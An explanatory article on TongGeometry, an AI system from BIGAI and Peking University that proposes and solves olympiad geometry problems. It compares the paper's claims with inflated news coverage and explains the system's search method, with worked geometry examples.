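# TongGeometry in the news: the claims of a Chinese general-AI breakthrough and what the system does

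## What TongGeometry is and who built it

TongGeometry is a computer program that invents and solves plane geometry problems at the level of school mathematics olympiads. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University built it. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 26 January 2026, describes the program and its test results. The next day, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran a report by 杨雪 (Yang Xue, 2026), *我国在通用人工智能逻辑推理领域实现重大跨越*. Its headline describes a major Chinese leap in the logical reasoning of "general AI" (通用人工智能), a term that can mean general-purpose AI or human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). China Daily (2026) published a report in English on 28 January, and on 29 January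 Peking University reposted Holly Chik's article for the South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026).

One of the program's two jobs is solving geometry problems. It takes one problem, which someone has first translated into a formal notation called the problem language, and produces a proof. The proof gives any extra points it uses, then a numbered list of statements with the reason for each. The preprint of *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes two such proofs for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The shorter one adds a single point and then runs to 33 lines.

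As a proposer, TongGeometry builds figures step by step without being given a question, guided by statistics from 196 past olympiad problems. It deduces what is true of each figure and keeps the facts whose proofs need something the statement leaves out. In 30 days of computing, it produced 6.7 billion new problems with proofs. People picked ten from an early batch and sent them to competitions. TongGeometry proposes and solves problems only in plane geometry.

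"Tong" means "general" in Chinese. BIGAI and its partners use the word for a series of models, so a reader can infer little about TongGeometry from it. The full Chinese name, 通矩模型, combines "tong" with the word for a carpenter's square.

### Olympiad geometry and the missing point

The IMO is a yearly international contest for school students, held since 1959. Contestants face six problems from algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. A typical geometry problem describes a figure in words (a triangle, a circle or two, some points where lines cross) and asks for a proof that, for example, three points always lie on one line or two angles are always equal. A student who knows about angles, similar triangles and circles has most of the tools needed, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe the best of these problems as "deceptively simple".

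Much of the difficulty in a geometry problem lies in objects that the problem never mentions. Suppose sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. We have only one equation and no obvious pair of shapes to compare. But a line from A to D, the midpoint of BC, divides the triangle into two smaller ones, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC is given, BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and both triangles share AD. Two triangles whose three sides match are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

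Point D, which appears in neither the question nor the conclusion, is what geometers call an auxiliary construction. The hard part is thinking of D, since checking that it works takes only three lines.

An olympiad figure has far more candidates. Suppose it has ten points, no three of them on a line. The lines through pairs of them can cross in as many as 630 new places, and any of these could be the point the proof needs. If the proof needs three such points in succession, there are more than 250 million possible sequences, not counting midpoints, reflections, perpendiculars or circles. In principle the choice is unlimited, since any point in the plane can be added. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, traces research on the problem back to 1959.

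For decades, programmers wrote down tricks for adding new points. Trinh and colleagues describe one earlier program with 75 rules of deduction and 18 hand-written hints for new points. For example, when two equal segments meet at a right angle, one hint is to extend one of them through the corner by its own length. Such hints help with problems that fit them, but good olympiad problems often don't fit any.

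### The neuro-symbolic idea, and AlphaGeometry

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry both split the work between two kinds of program.

The first is a deductive database. It holds a fixed set of geometric rules, each of the form "if P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ are all true, then Q is true". The program starts with the facts given in the problem, applies every rule that fits, adds the results to those facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If the rules are sound, every fact it adds follows from the givens. But the program can only reason about points that are already in the figure.

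The second is a language model, a neural network trained on many examples to continue a text. It can suggest "D as the midpoint of BC" when the problem so far resembles others in which that helped. The suggestion may not help, and language models of that period were poor at writing whole geometry proofs by themselves. When Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for complete proofs, they found errors of grammar and meaning throughout.

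A neuro-symbolic system alternates between a deductive database and a language model. On the isosceles triangle, which is also the introductory example in the AlphaGeometry paper, the database first derives all the facts it can without reaching the goal. The language model then adds the midpoint D, and the database runs again on the larger figure and derives that the two angles are equal. If it had not, the model would have added another point, and the process would have repeated until the system found a proof or reached its limit.

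A bad guess, such as a pointless midpoint, slows the program by giving the database more true statements to work through, but it cannot lead to a false proof. This guarantee covers only the formal version of the problem. If the person who translated the question got it wrong, the program will correctly prove some other theorem. In AlphaGeometry's problem language, the goal of the school example is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle from BA to BC equals the angle from CB to CA, and one wrong letter changes the claim.

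The paper and nearly all the coverage compare TongGeometry with AlphaGeometry, which a team at Google DeepMind and New York University published in *Nature* on 17 January 2024. The team's main obstacle was training data, because hardly any human geometry proofs exist in a form that a machine can check. So they had a program draw random figures and deduce everything it could about them. For each conclusion, the program could trace which parts of the figure the proof had used. Any of those parts that were not needed to state the conclusion served as examples of auxiliary constructions. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, roughly 9 million of which contained auxiliary points. With a language model trained on this synthetic data, AlphaGeometry performed nearly as well as the average IMO gold medalist on 30 past problems.

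TongGeometry keeps this division of labor. Zhang and colleagues redesigned the deductive database and the search for training problems. They also use two language models instead of AlphaGeometry's one: a policy model that suggests constructions and a value model that estimates how many steps remain. In the supplement to their preprint, they call AlphaGeometry's approach to auxiliary points "a data-driven method similar to ours" but fault it for exploring too little of the space of olympiad problems.

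### The institutions, the people and the money

BIGAI is a young institute with close ties to the state. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as a non-profit research body that has support from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology and works with Peking University and Tsinghua University. Its declared goal is AGI. BIGAI's *About Us* page calls its approach to AGI "small data, big tasks", which draws on cognitive science and developmental psychology.

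Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that BIGAI was founded in 2020 and has recruited some 30 top scientists who studied at leading American and British research universities. CSET also reports that BIGAI's founder, Zhu Songchun, told high-level state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite," China's Cold War program to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. State media would have had reason to take an interest in any BIGAI paper.

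Zhu Songchun made a career in computer vision in the United States. According to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu took a doctorate at Harvard in 1996, joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002 and became a full professor there in 2006. (Journals print the names in Western order, so Zhu Songchun appears as Song-Chun Zhu and Zhang Chi as Chi Zhang.) The South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* linked Zhu's move back to China with Beijing's wish to lead the world in AI.

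In 2020 Zhu became director of both BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the only two institutions listed on the preprint. The "joint research team" in the news reports was therefore a collaboration between two bodies with the same director, and four of the eight authors, including Zhu, belonged to both. China Daily also lists three other units of Peking University as participants: the School of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences, the School of Intelligence Science and Technology, and the Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

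The first author, Zhang Chi, is a researcher at BIGAI and did a large part of the work. The preprint's statement of contributions credits Zhang alone with data curation, investigation, validation and the first draft, and credits Zhang and Song Jiajun with the software. Zhu Yixin, an assistant professor at Peking University and a corresponding author, helped raise the money and edit the paper. Peking University's *Yixin Zhu* lists a doctorate from UCLA in 2018, with Zhu Songchun as adviser. Zhang Chi and Zhu Yixin are the two authors the Chinese reports quote.

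Zhang and colleagues declare only Chinese funding in the preprint, nearly all of it plainly public. The National Science and Technology Major Project, a central government program, supported every author. Zhu Yixin and Ma Yuxi also held a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. BIGAI, which also receives state support, paid part of the costs for everyone except Zhu Yixin. The team declares no competing interests and describes the project as two years of work.

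According to the acknowledgments, two people abroad helped with the project. Patrik Bak, who wrote an earlier generator of geometry problems, discussed in detail how to choose good proposals, and Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, helped evaluate problems for an American contest. Chen had also evaluated some proofs by AlphaGeometry, the rival system, and praised them as "verifiable and clean" in Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*.

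### From preprint to news

The main dates run as follows.

- **17 January 2024.** *Nature* publishes the AlphaGeometry paper.
- **14 December 2024.** Zhang and colleagues post the TongGeometry preprint. It has the same title and the same eight authors as the later journal article.
- **February 2025.** Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe DeepMind's much stronger successor, which had already taken part in DeepMind's silver-medal result at the 2024 IMO.
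- **July 2025.** ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team, in *Seed-Prover* (2025), presents Seed-Geometry, a geometry solver that "builds on the success of TongGeometry".
- **26 January 2026.** *Nature Machine Intelligence* publishes the TongGeometry article. On a personal page for *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), Zhu Yixin lists it as the cover article of the January issue.
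- **27 January 2026.** The first news reports appear.

TongGeometry had been public for 13 months when it became news. The preprint already contained the results that news reports would repeat: the 6.7 billion problems, the three that competitions adopted, and the full score on the 30 IMO problems. A year between preprint and journal publication is ordinary in science, and peer review takes up much of that time. But other teams had made progress in the meantime, which affects how a reader should interpret a word like "breakthrough" in a report from January 2026.

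ByteDance's engineers built Seed-Geometry on TongGeometry. They rewrote the deduction engine in C++, which made it about 100 times as fast as TongGeometry's, and dropped the value model after finding that its estimates could do more harm than good. They entered Seed-Geometry in the 2025 IMO as part of a larger system. Once people had translated that year's geometry problem for it, Seed-Geometry solved the problem in two seconds, six months before the press introduced TongGeometry.

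## What the news reports claimed, and how the wording changed on the way from the paper

The press coverage of TongGeometry comes mainly from two sources. The first is Yang's Chinese-language report for Science and Technology Daily, which the news site Huanqiu carried on the morning of 27 January 2026. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) published an English text the same day, quoting the same two researchers in the same order. Either one outlet translated the other's text or both worked from a common handout. China Daily ran the Xinhua text word for word on 28 January. The second source is the South China Morning Post, where Holly Chik worked from the journal article and quoted it at length.

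Yang and Xinhua said that Chinese researchers had built a general AI system and overtaken DeepMind. Chik said that a Chinese system had outperformed its US competitors at olympiad geometry, "according to its developers". Later articles draw on one or both of these versions.

### The authors toned down their abstract

Zhang and colleagues made stronger claims in their December 2024 preprint than in the journal. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, a test set of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022, "outperforming gold medalists for the first time". In the journal abstract, they changed that phrase to "outperforming average top human competitors on this specific dataset", and changed "the most extensive repository of geometry theorems to date" to "a larger repository".

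The published abstract contains an odd sentence, which says that TongGeometry both discovers and solves problems, "becoming an artificial intelligence system to achieve this dual capability". One would expect "the first artificial intelligence system". A reviewer or editor may have asked for "the first" to be removed, though this is a guess. The abstract does not call TongGeometry the first at anything.

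The journal article contains a caveat that the preprint lacks. Chik quotes it as "we do not claim TongGeometry surpasses an average IMO gold medallist in geometry generally". The caveat is warranted because IMO-AG-30 includes only problems that fit AlphaGeometry's formal notation, while contestants have to attempt whatever problems they are given. Chervonyi and colleagues found that the notation covered 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

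The claims became narrower between the preprint and the journal article. The Chinese report, which appeared a day after the journal article, made much broader claims than either version.

### Who said "first", and about what

Yang opens by calling TongGeometry the world's first (全球首个) general AI system that can both pose and solve problems. "First" refers to the combination, since AlphaGeometry could already solve such problems. But a reader who skims may well remember only "the world's first general AI system".

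Zhang and colleagues don't quite make this claim in the preprint. They contrast TongGeometry with "existing systems that merely solve problems like students", but the only "first" they claim in the abstract concerns the gold medalists' score. Yang doesn't mention gold medalists.

Yang's report also quotes Zhang Chi as saying that the team was the first in the world to move from "imitative solving" to "autonomous creation". Yang adds, without attributing the claim to anyone, that AI-made problems had entered a high-level human mathematics contest for the first time.

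Huanqiu had published a shorter version of the report five minutes earlier. Its headline, *全球首个!国产AI出的题被收入高规格人类数学竞赛* (Yang, 2026), opens with "World's first!" and then says that high-level human contests have accepted problems set by a Chinese AI. This version prints Zhang Chi's sentence about the change to autonomous creation without quotation marks, so readers can take it as the newspaper's own judgment.

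Xinhua's English text is more restrained on this point. Its opening sentence describes "a general artificial intelligence (AGI) system capable of both" jobs, without calling it the "world's first". The words "a global first" appear once, in a quotation from Zhang Chi. Xinhua's Chinese service may have worded the story differently.

The phrase "world's first" was already familiar around BIGAI. In 2024 the institute presented Tongtong, an animated little girl who can talk and offer help. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) reported that a major technology forum had picked Tongtong as one of the year's ten significant achievements. BIGAI still used 全球首个 ("world's first") for Tongtong in a July 2026 brochure, which also says that the city government's annual work report had mentioned the project. Yang's opening sentence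 follows the same pattern, with "world's first" followed by "general" and then the product.

### Where "AGI" came from

Yang uses the ambiguous term 通用人工智能 in the opening sentence without explaining it. "AGI" appears only once in the report, near the end, in a quotation from Zhu Yixin, who says a path that doesn't depend on masses of labeled data is the key to developing AGI. On Zhu's account, AGI is a goal and TongGeometry is evidence for one way of reaching it.

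Xinhua described TongGeometry as an AGI system in the first sentence of its English article, but further down it quoted Zhu referring to AGI as something still to be developed.

Other outlets removed the remaining ambiguity. Creati.ai's *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* (2026) rearranged Xinhua's words into "an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) system", the standard English name for human-level AI. The Italian Trade Agency's Beijing office summarized the Xinhua story in its *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026) for the week of 2 to 8 February, calling TongGeometry "an AGI (general artificial intelligence) system" and a mark of progress toward "small-data AGI". Within about ten days, a foreign government agency was repeating as fact a label that the paper's abstract never uses. The newsletter's three-sentence summary mentions IMO geometry problems but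 does not indicate that the system works only on plane geometry.

Chik avoided the problem by taking the authors' own description, "a neuro-symbolic system", and never uses "general AI" or "AGI".

### DeepMind, "international" rivals and American ones

Yang ends by claiming that TongGeometry has comprehensively surpassed the top international level, "represented by DeepMind", in both performance and range of functions. Xinhua moved this claim up to its second paragraph, writing that the system "has fully outperformed international benchmarks, including DeepMind's AlphaGeometry".

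Neither outlet attributes the claim to anyone. Zhu Yixin's quoted claim about raw performance is milder: the system can 对标 (roughly, "stand comparison with") the most advanced international AI. Zhu then claims a lead in two vaguer areas, understanding the beauty that underlies logic and discovering scientific laws. Zhang and colleagues do write in their abstract that TongGeometry "surpasses the existing state of the art" on olympiad-level problems, so the reporters didn't invent the comparison with other systems, but they added "fully" and "comprehensively."

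Yang, Xinhua and Chik all leave out AlphaGeometry2, although Chervonyi and colleagues had announced almost a year earlier that it "has now surpassed an average gold medalist". Xinhua names "DeepMind's AlphaGeometry" as the international benchmark, meaning the system of January 2024. Readers in January 2026 could not tell from these reports that DeepMind had since built a stronger one.

Chik's report was the first to describe the rivals as American. The description is fair, as Google owns DeepMind and the other group behind AlphaGeometry was at New York University. The plural in "US competitors" also has some basis, because Zhang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models alongside AlphaGeometry in the preprint. But the wording turned a comparison of programs into one of countries, and other outlets repeated that comparison. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper that reprinted the article on 30 January,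 added a line under the headline in which researchers say the system "outperforms American competitors". *Chinese AI system sets new benchmark in Olympiad-level geometry solving* (2026), from the Indian site The Mainstream, has "surpassed leading American models" in its first sentence, without "according to its developers". The job-listings site AcademicJobs followed with *TongGeometry*, which has a section on how the system "Outperforms US Rivals" and concludes that it "challenges US dominance".

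Yang's report praises the "superiority of original domestic technology" and looks forward to China taking the lead in more fields. It also calls TongGeometry 自主研发 ("independently developed"), a stock phrase of Chinese technology policy that Xinhua kept and Chik did not use.

### The main claims side by side

The table compares the three main reports with the authors' own wording. Its last column draws on both the preprint and the journal abstract.

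| Claim | Yang, in Chinese | Xinhua, in English | Chik, for the Post | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | "General AI system" | "General artificial intelligence (AGI) system" | Not claimed | "Neuro-symbolic system" for plane geometry |
| First to pose and solve | "World's first" | "Global first", only in Zhang Chi's quotation | Existing models can only solve | Existing systems "merely solve"; no claim to be first |
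| Beats rivals | Comprehensively surpasses the top international level | "Fully outperformed" AlphaGeometry | Outperformed US competitors, according to its developers | Higher scores than AlphaGeometry on two test sets |
| One consumer graphics card | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 32 processor cores | Yes, with 32 processor cores |
| Small data | "Small data, big task", quoting Zhu Yixin | The same quotation | Not claimed | 196 past problems as a guide, 6.7 billion generated ones |
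| Independently developed | Yes | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Problems accepted | Three, in a Beijing contest and a US one | Three, all in the Beijing contest | One chosen in Beijing, two shortlisted in the US | One chosen in Beijing, two shortlisted in the US |

### How the numbers changed

Some of the changes came from cutting a sentence short. In the journal abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that TongGeometry "solved all International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems in the IMO-AG-30 benchmark". Dropping the last four words makes the claim much bigger. Yang says the system solved all the olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years, and Xinhua says it solved "all International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 onward". Creati.ai's rewrite extends the period "to the present". The benchmark contains only 30 problems, none later than 2022. Zhang and colleagues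 also report a proof for the 2024 geometry problem, but that is a separate result.

AcademicJobs' *TongGeometry Revolutionizes AI Math Reasoning* reports 25 years of problems as 25 problems. Its table lists TongGeometry's score as "25/25 (2000-2024)" directly above AlphaGeometry's 25 out of 30, which makes it look as if the two systems solved the same number of problems.

The wording of the 38-minute figure changed in a similar way. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that TongGeometry "solves each of them within 38 minutes", so 38 minutes is the time for the slowest problem. Yang and Xinhua write that it can solve all the problems in 38 minutes or less, which could mean the time for each problem or for the whole set. Chik's report has the same ambiguity, and its "less than half the time" compares the 38 minutes with the 90 that Zhang and colleagues give for AlphaGeometry on a much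 larger machine. The ITA Beijing Office and Creati.ai both say that TongGeometry solved the whole set in "under 38 minutes".

Yang and Xinhua also write that a single consumer graphics card is enough, but they omit the 32 processor cores that the paper lists alongside it.

AcademicJobs introduced figures that can't be right. Its first article gives TongGeometry's average time as 1.5 seconds per problem. If the slowest of the 25 problems took about 38 minutes, that problem alone would raise the average to more than 90 seconds. The same article says AlphaGeometry used 32 H100 graphics cards, but Zhang and colleagues list four V100s, an older and slower type. The site's second article correctly gives four V100s but says that TongGeometry's deductive core by itself solved 55.2% of the problems in MO-TG-225, the larger test set that the team assembled. The core solved 101 of the 225 problems,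 or 45%; 55.2% is its share of the 183 that the full system solved. The article also mentions "the 1056 possible configurations", which is probably 10⁵⁶ without its superscript, since the program explored more than 140 million distinct paths while searching for problems.

Zhang and colleagues used 196 past olympiad problems as "guiding statistics" for the search, and Chik wrote that the system was "drawing on" them. The Mainstream wrote that the developers "trained" it on the 196 problems. In fact, the two language models learned from problems that TongGeometry had generated, and Zhang and colleagues state that none of the MO-TG-225 test problems were in the training data. The test problems came from the same pool as the 196, so a reader who knew that and believed The Mainstream would conclude that the team had tested the system on its own training examples.

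### From coach to master teacher

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues compare earlier systems to students and TongGeometry to a geometry coach, usually introducing the comparison with "by analogy". Yang called the student an 优等生, one who gets full marks, and the coach a 出题名师, a famous teacher known for setting problems. Xinhua translated these terms as "honor student" and "master teacher". Yang also said that TongGeometry shows "a higher dimension of intelligence", a claim with no equivalent in the preprint or the journal abstract.

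Creati.ai later presented the comparison as a technical specification, in a table that gives TongGeometry's "Primary Role" as "Master Teacher" and AlphaGeometry's as "Passive Solver". Yang and Xinhua had put "passive solver" in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone, but Creati.ai wrote that "researchers" had described AlphaGeometry this way.

The talk of a master teacher obscures the part people played in choosing the problems. Zhang Chi told Yang that TongGeometry can "precisely capture" problems that meet the aesthetic standards of human mathematicians, meaning problems whose proofs are much harder than their figures are to build. But in the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call choosing suitable contest problems from the billions available an "unresolved" challenge, because no automatic way of assessing them exists. They wrote a set of scoring rules, then asked an IMO gold medalist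 and a student member of the Chinese national team to go through a batch by hand. Yang, Xinhua and Creati.ai leave these two people out, so their readers would naturally assume that the program had picked the winning problems itself. Chik does write that "the researchers then selected 10 problems".

### Which caveats survived

Of the three main reports, only Chik's includes the authors' statement that they "do not claim" to surpass gold medalists in geometry generally. It directly follows their claim that their system is the first automated one to beat the average gold medalist "on this benchmark". Chik also gives the years the test set covers and credits statements to the researchers about a dozen times in a short article.

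Xinhua and Yang both left out the caveat. The omission did less harm than it might seem, because neither compares TongGeometry with gold medalists. But they also left out two limits that their readers needed to know. The results come from two fixed sets of past problems, and someone has to translate each problem before the system can work on it. Chik describes the set of 30 IMO problems but not the larger set, and doesn't mention the translation.

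The Star printed the caveat because it reprinted Chik's whole article. The Mainstream and AcademicJobs, which share Chik's American angle, dropped it. AcademicJobs also described the results on IMO-AG-30 as "superhuman performance", though Zhang and colleagues had specifically declined to make such a claim about geometry in general.

None of these reports quotes a named person from outside the team about TongGeometry. Yang and Xinhua quote Zhang Chi and Zhu Yixin, and Chik quotes only the paper. Creati.ai cites Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, but only on the state of the field. In its first article, AcademicJobs says that "experts hail it as a paradigm shift" but names no expert. An outside geometer or a rival developer could have told any of these reporters about AlphaGeometry2.

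### How the press presented AlphaGeometry in 2024

Western coverage of AlphaGeometry was similar in some ways. On the day the paper came out, Fortune published *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* (Kahn, 2024), which also quotes no outside expert. Kahn writes that many people see better reasoning as a crucial step toward AI that matches human abilities across a wider range of tasks, which is close to what Zhu Yixin said about AGI. The DeepMind paper used grand language too. Trinh and colleagues open their abstract by calling olympiad-level theorem proving "a notable milestone in human-level automated reasoning".

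Kahn also wrote, incorrectly, that DeepMind took past IMO questions and generated 100 million similar ones. The program actually started from random figures. Evidently, reports about Chinese systems are not the only ones that contain errors about training data.

Kahn's article is a small sample, but it differs from Yang's and Xinhua's in ways that affect what a reader would believe. Kahn describes AlphaGeometry as software for geometry proofs and never calls the system itself general AI. The article describes a race between companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic as DeepMind's rivals. Kahn writes that AlphaGeometry's results are "almost on par" with those of gold medalists, which matches the scores.

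Kahn also reports that the DeepMind researchers acknowledged weaknesses in AlphaGeometry. They said that many of its proofs were less elegant than human ones and took significantly more steps. They thought the system might have found theorems unknown to mathematics, but said that it would take more research to find out. Zhang Chi and Zhu Yixin mention no weakness of TongGeometry in the remarks that Yang and Xinhua quote, although their paper contained at least one that a reporter could have used.

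## How the system finds new problems, and which ones competitions accepted

TongGeometry finds problems by drawing a figure first and then posing a question about it. This search uses no language model, since the two models that help the system solve problems were trained on the search's results.

### Draw, deduce and trace back

A typical figure begins with a triangle. At each step the program adds one element, such as the midpoint of a side, a circle through three points or the point where two lines cross. The deductive database then derives every fact it can about the new figure, most of them uninteresting. For example, if D is the midpoint of BC, the database records that BD equals DC.

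To find the interesting facts, the program traces each fact g back through its proof. Let S(g) be the constructions needed to state g, which are those that define its points and any earlier constructions they depend on. Let P(g) be the constructions that the proof uses, along with everything they depend on. The auxiliary constructions are those in P(g) but not in S(g).

If nothing is left over, the program drops the fact, because the standard rules are enough to prove it from the figure as stated. Otherwise, the program removes what is left over from the question and keeps it for the answer. In the isosceles triangle, this would be the midpoint D. Zhang and colleagues store each problem as a triplet of context, goal and auxiliaries.

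The program therefore has a proof of each problem before posing it, and doesn't need to check separately whether the problem can be solved.

Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the rules available. A student using coordinates can prove many olympiad facts by long calculation, without adding anything to the figure. TongGeometry's rules deal with angles, ratios, circles, and similar or congruent triangles, as olympiad solutions usually do, and under those rules there is often no proof without the extra point.

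### A worked example

In one example from the journal article, D is the midpoint of side BC of a triangle ABC, and E is the incenter, the center of the circle that touches all three sides. The circle touches BC at F, CA at G and AB at H. The lines EF and GH cross at I. The article gives the fact to prove as AI = DI.

As a statement about lengths, this is false for most triangles. For example, if B is (0, 0), C is (21, 0) and A is (5, 12), the sides are 13, 20 and 21. Then D is (10.5, 0), E is about (7, 4.67) and I is about (7, 7.64), so AI is about 4.8 and DI is about 8.4. In general, AI divided by DI equals (AB + AC − BC) / BC, so the two lengths are equal only when AB and AC add up to twice BC.

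However, I does lie on the line AD in every triangle, by a classical theorem. In the sample proofs in the preprint's supplement, TongGeometry records that A, I and Z are on one line as `eqline (AI, IZ)`, meaning that AI and IZ are the same line. It has a separate term, `cong`, for equal lengths. "AI = DI" seems more likely to be a correct but badly written short form of `eqline` than a mathematical mistake.

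The usual proof adds two points, P and Q, where the line through I parallel to BC meets AB and AC. Angles EHP and EIP are both right angles, so P, H, E and I lie on one circle, and angle EPI equals angle EHI. In the same way, angle EQI equals angle EGI. EG and EH are both radii of the inscribed circle, so triangle EGH has equal angles at G and H. Triangle EPQ therefore has equal angles at P and Q, so I is the midpoint of PQ. Since triangle APQ is a smaller copy of ABC, with I corresponding to D, the points A, I and D lie on one line. In the triangle above, P is about (3.18, 7.64) and Q is about (10.82, 7.64), and the point halfway between them is I.

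P and Q do not appear in the question. If the search happens to draw them along with everything else, the database can derive that A, I and D are on one line. The trace then shows that the proof used P and Q, although the statement doesn't need them. The program removes both points, which leaves an olympiad-style problem.

### How the search avoids drowning

The trouble with this method is the number of possible figures. Zhang and colleagues use several devices to keep it down.

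TongGeometry arranges figures as a tree. Each branch adds one element, and each path from the root is one way of building a figure. Many paths lead to the same figure. For example, drawing the midpoint of BC and then the midpoint of CA gives the same result as drawing them in the reverse order. Eight independent elements can be drawn in 40,320 different orders, and a simple search would treat each order as a separate discovery.

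To avoid duplicates, the program uses a canonical ordering, which is one standard way of writing down each figure. Two paths to the same figure then produce the same description, and the program keeps only one of them. This appears to be the "normalized representation" that Yang and Xinhua mention. Both say it shrinks the search space by several orders of magnitude, which is plausible given how fast the number of orderings grows.

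The system also tracks symmetry. Contest setters like symmetric problems, and Zhang and colleagues call symmetry "typically essential" to an elegant one. A symmetry map records which points change places when two corners of the triangle swap names. In the incenter example, swapping B and C also swaps G and H, while A, D, E, F and I stay where they are and the problem's wording stays the same. The triangle itself doesn't have to be symmetric (the one above has sides of 13, 20 and 21), because the map tracks symmetry in the problem's description.

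A caption in the news article that Peking University reposted describes the search as moving through the tree "while preserving symmetry". This means that an element drawn on B's side of the figure needs a matching element on C's side. The symmetry can also be threefold, with all three corners playing the same role.

The search also relies on people's earlier work. The statistics from the 196 past olympiad problems guide it toward the kinds of figures that problem setters draw, so the word "autonomous" in the news reports needs some qualification.

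Finally, the program saves promising diagrams in a buffer so that later searches can start from them. Good problems often start from a diagram that is already rich, and reaching one by chance is slow. If the right next element came up one time in 20, getting six right in a row would take an average of 64 million attempts.

Some of the saved figures were already well known. One contains the mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and also touches, from inside, the circle through its corners. The line through the incenter E perpendicular to AE passes through both points where this circle touches the sides. Evan Chen, the US olympiad coach, wrote a handout on the figure, and according to Zhang and colleagues a US coach has called it the "richest configuration". The program found this figure, which is decent evidence that it explores the same kinds of figures as human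 experts, though one would also expect this from a search that imitates the statistics of their problems.

### What the 6.7 billion are

The preprint gives exact counts for the search.

| What the search counted | Number |
|---|---:|
| Paths explored | 170,883,417 |
| Different paths | 143,379,886 |
| Pairs of context and auxiliaries | 109,157,477 |
| Different pairs | 70,703,508 |
| Problems, after filtering | 6,688,310,403 |
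| Symmetric problems | 4,096,680,574 |

About three-fifths of the 6.7 billion problems are symmetric. The problems come from 71 million different pairs of context and auxiliaries. On average, each pair yields about 95 problems that differ only in their goal, so a student who had solved one might then solve several of the others almost at once.

The 6.7 billion problems use roughly 70 million different setups, and even these can have a good deal in common. This overlap hardly matters for training a language model, since each goal comes with its own proof.

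Canonical ordering removes repeats within TongGeometry's own output, but it doesn't detect theorems that people already know, so not every problem the system finds is new. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search found well-known lemmas. One of them is about a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H. The nine-point center, which is the center of the circle through the feet of the altitudes, lies halfway between A and the center of the circle through B, C and H.

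This lemma also appears in the supplement, with different letters, as the first of the four problems that the team proposed to the Beijing contest. The contest did not use it.

### From billions to ten

Reading the whole collection at one problem a minute would take more than 12,000 years, so the team began with their scoring rules, which were inspired by GeoGen, Patrik Bak's earlier problem generator.

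Proof length is one natural measure, and the preprint charts it against problem difficulty. It works tolerably well in geometry but less well elsewhere. In *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations*, Wei, Sun and Wang (2024) describe AIPS, another BIGAI program, which invents inequalities. They warn that long chains of reasoning in that field can produce trivial theorems, and that hard IMO inequalities typically take only two or three applications of a known inequality.

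Then the IMO gold medalist and the national-team student took over. They worked during the first phase of the search, before the contests' deadlines, so they could have seen only a small part of what it eventually produced. The team submitted ten problems, four to the Beijing contest and six to the American one.

Zhang Chi's test of a problem's aesthetic value is whether its proof is much harder than its figure. This test is sensible, and a program can apply it at least roughly by comparing the length of the proof with the number of constructions. Many famous problems fit this description.

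The claim that TongGeometry can "precisely capture" good problems goes too far, because a measure that did so would have made the two examiners unnecessary. The system is useful because it discards an enormous number of bad candidates, leaving a set in which good problems are common enough to be worth looking for. People still have to judge which ones are good.

People shaped the wording too. One problem for the American contest starts with two parallelograms and asks what condition two lines must satisfy for four points to lie on a circle. TongGeometry derives facts, and this one would normally become "prove that these four points lie on a circle". Presumably someone on the team rewrote it to ask for the condition because that made a better question.

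Zhang and colleagues also tried the ten proposals on AlphaGeometry, which solved three. This is some evidence that the problems were hard for the best-known geometry program of early 2024. It isn't a fair comparison of the two programs, though, because TongGeometry had already proved all ten problems before anyone chose them.

### The problem in the Beijing contest

Beijing's organizers used one of the four proposals in the 2024 National High School Mathematics League (Beijing), which the exam sheet reproduced in the preprint confirms. TongGeometry's problem is the second of the exam's four problems and the only one about geometry. It is worth 40 of the 180 points.

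The problem is roughly as follows. In an acute triangle ABC, the altitudes are AD, BE and CF. The line through F parallel to AC meets BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has center O and meets the line AC again at P. The line through P parallel to DE meets the line AD at Q. The task is to prove that OD equals OQ.

The result is correct and rather neat. In the triangle with sides 13, 20 and 21, for example, both lengths are about 19.7. TongGeometry's own version swaps the roles of A and C and uses other letters, but the diagram is the same. Both versions also name the point where the altitudes meet, although the question doesn't involve it.

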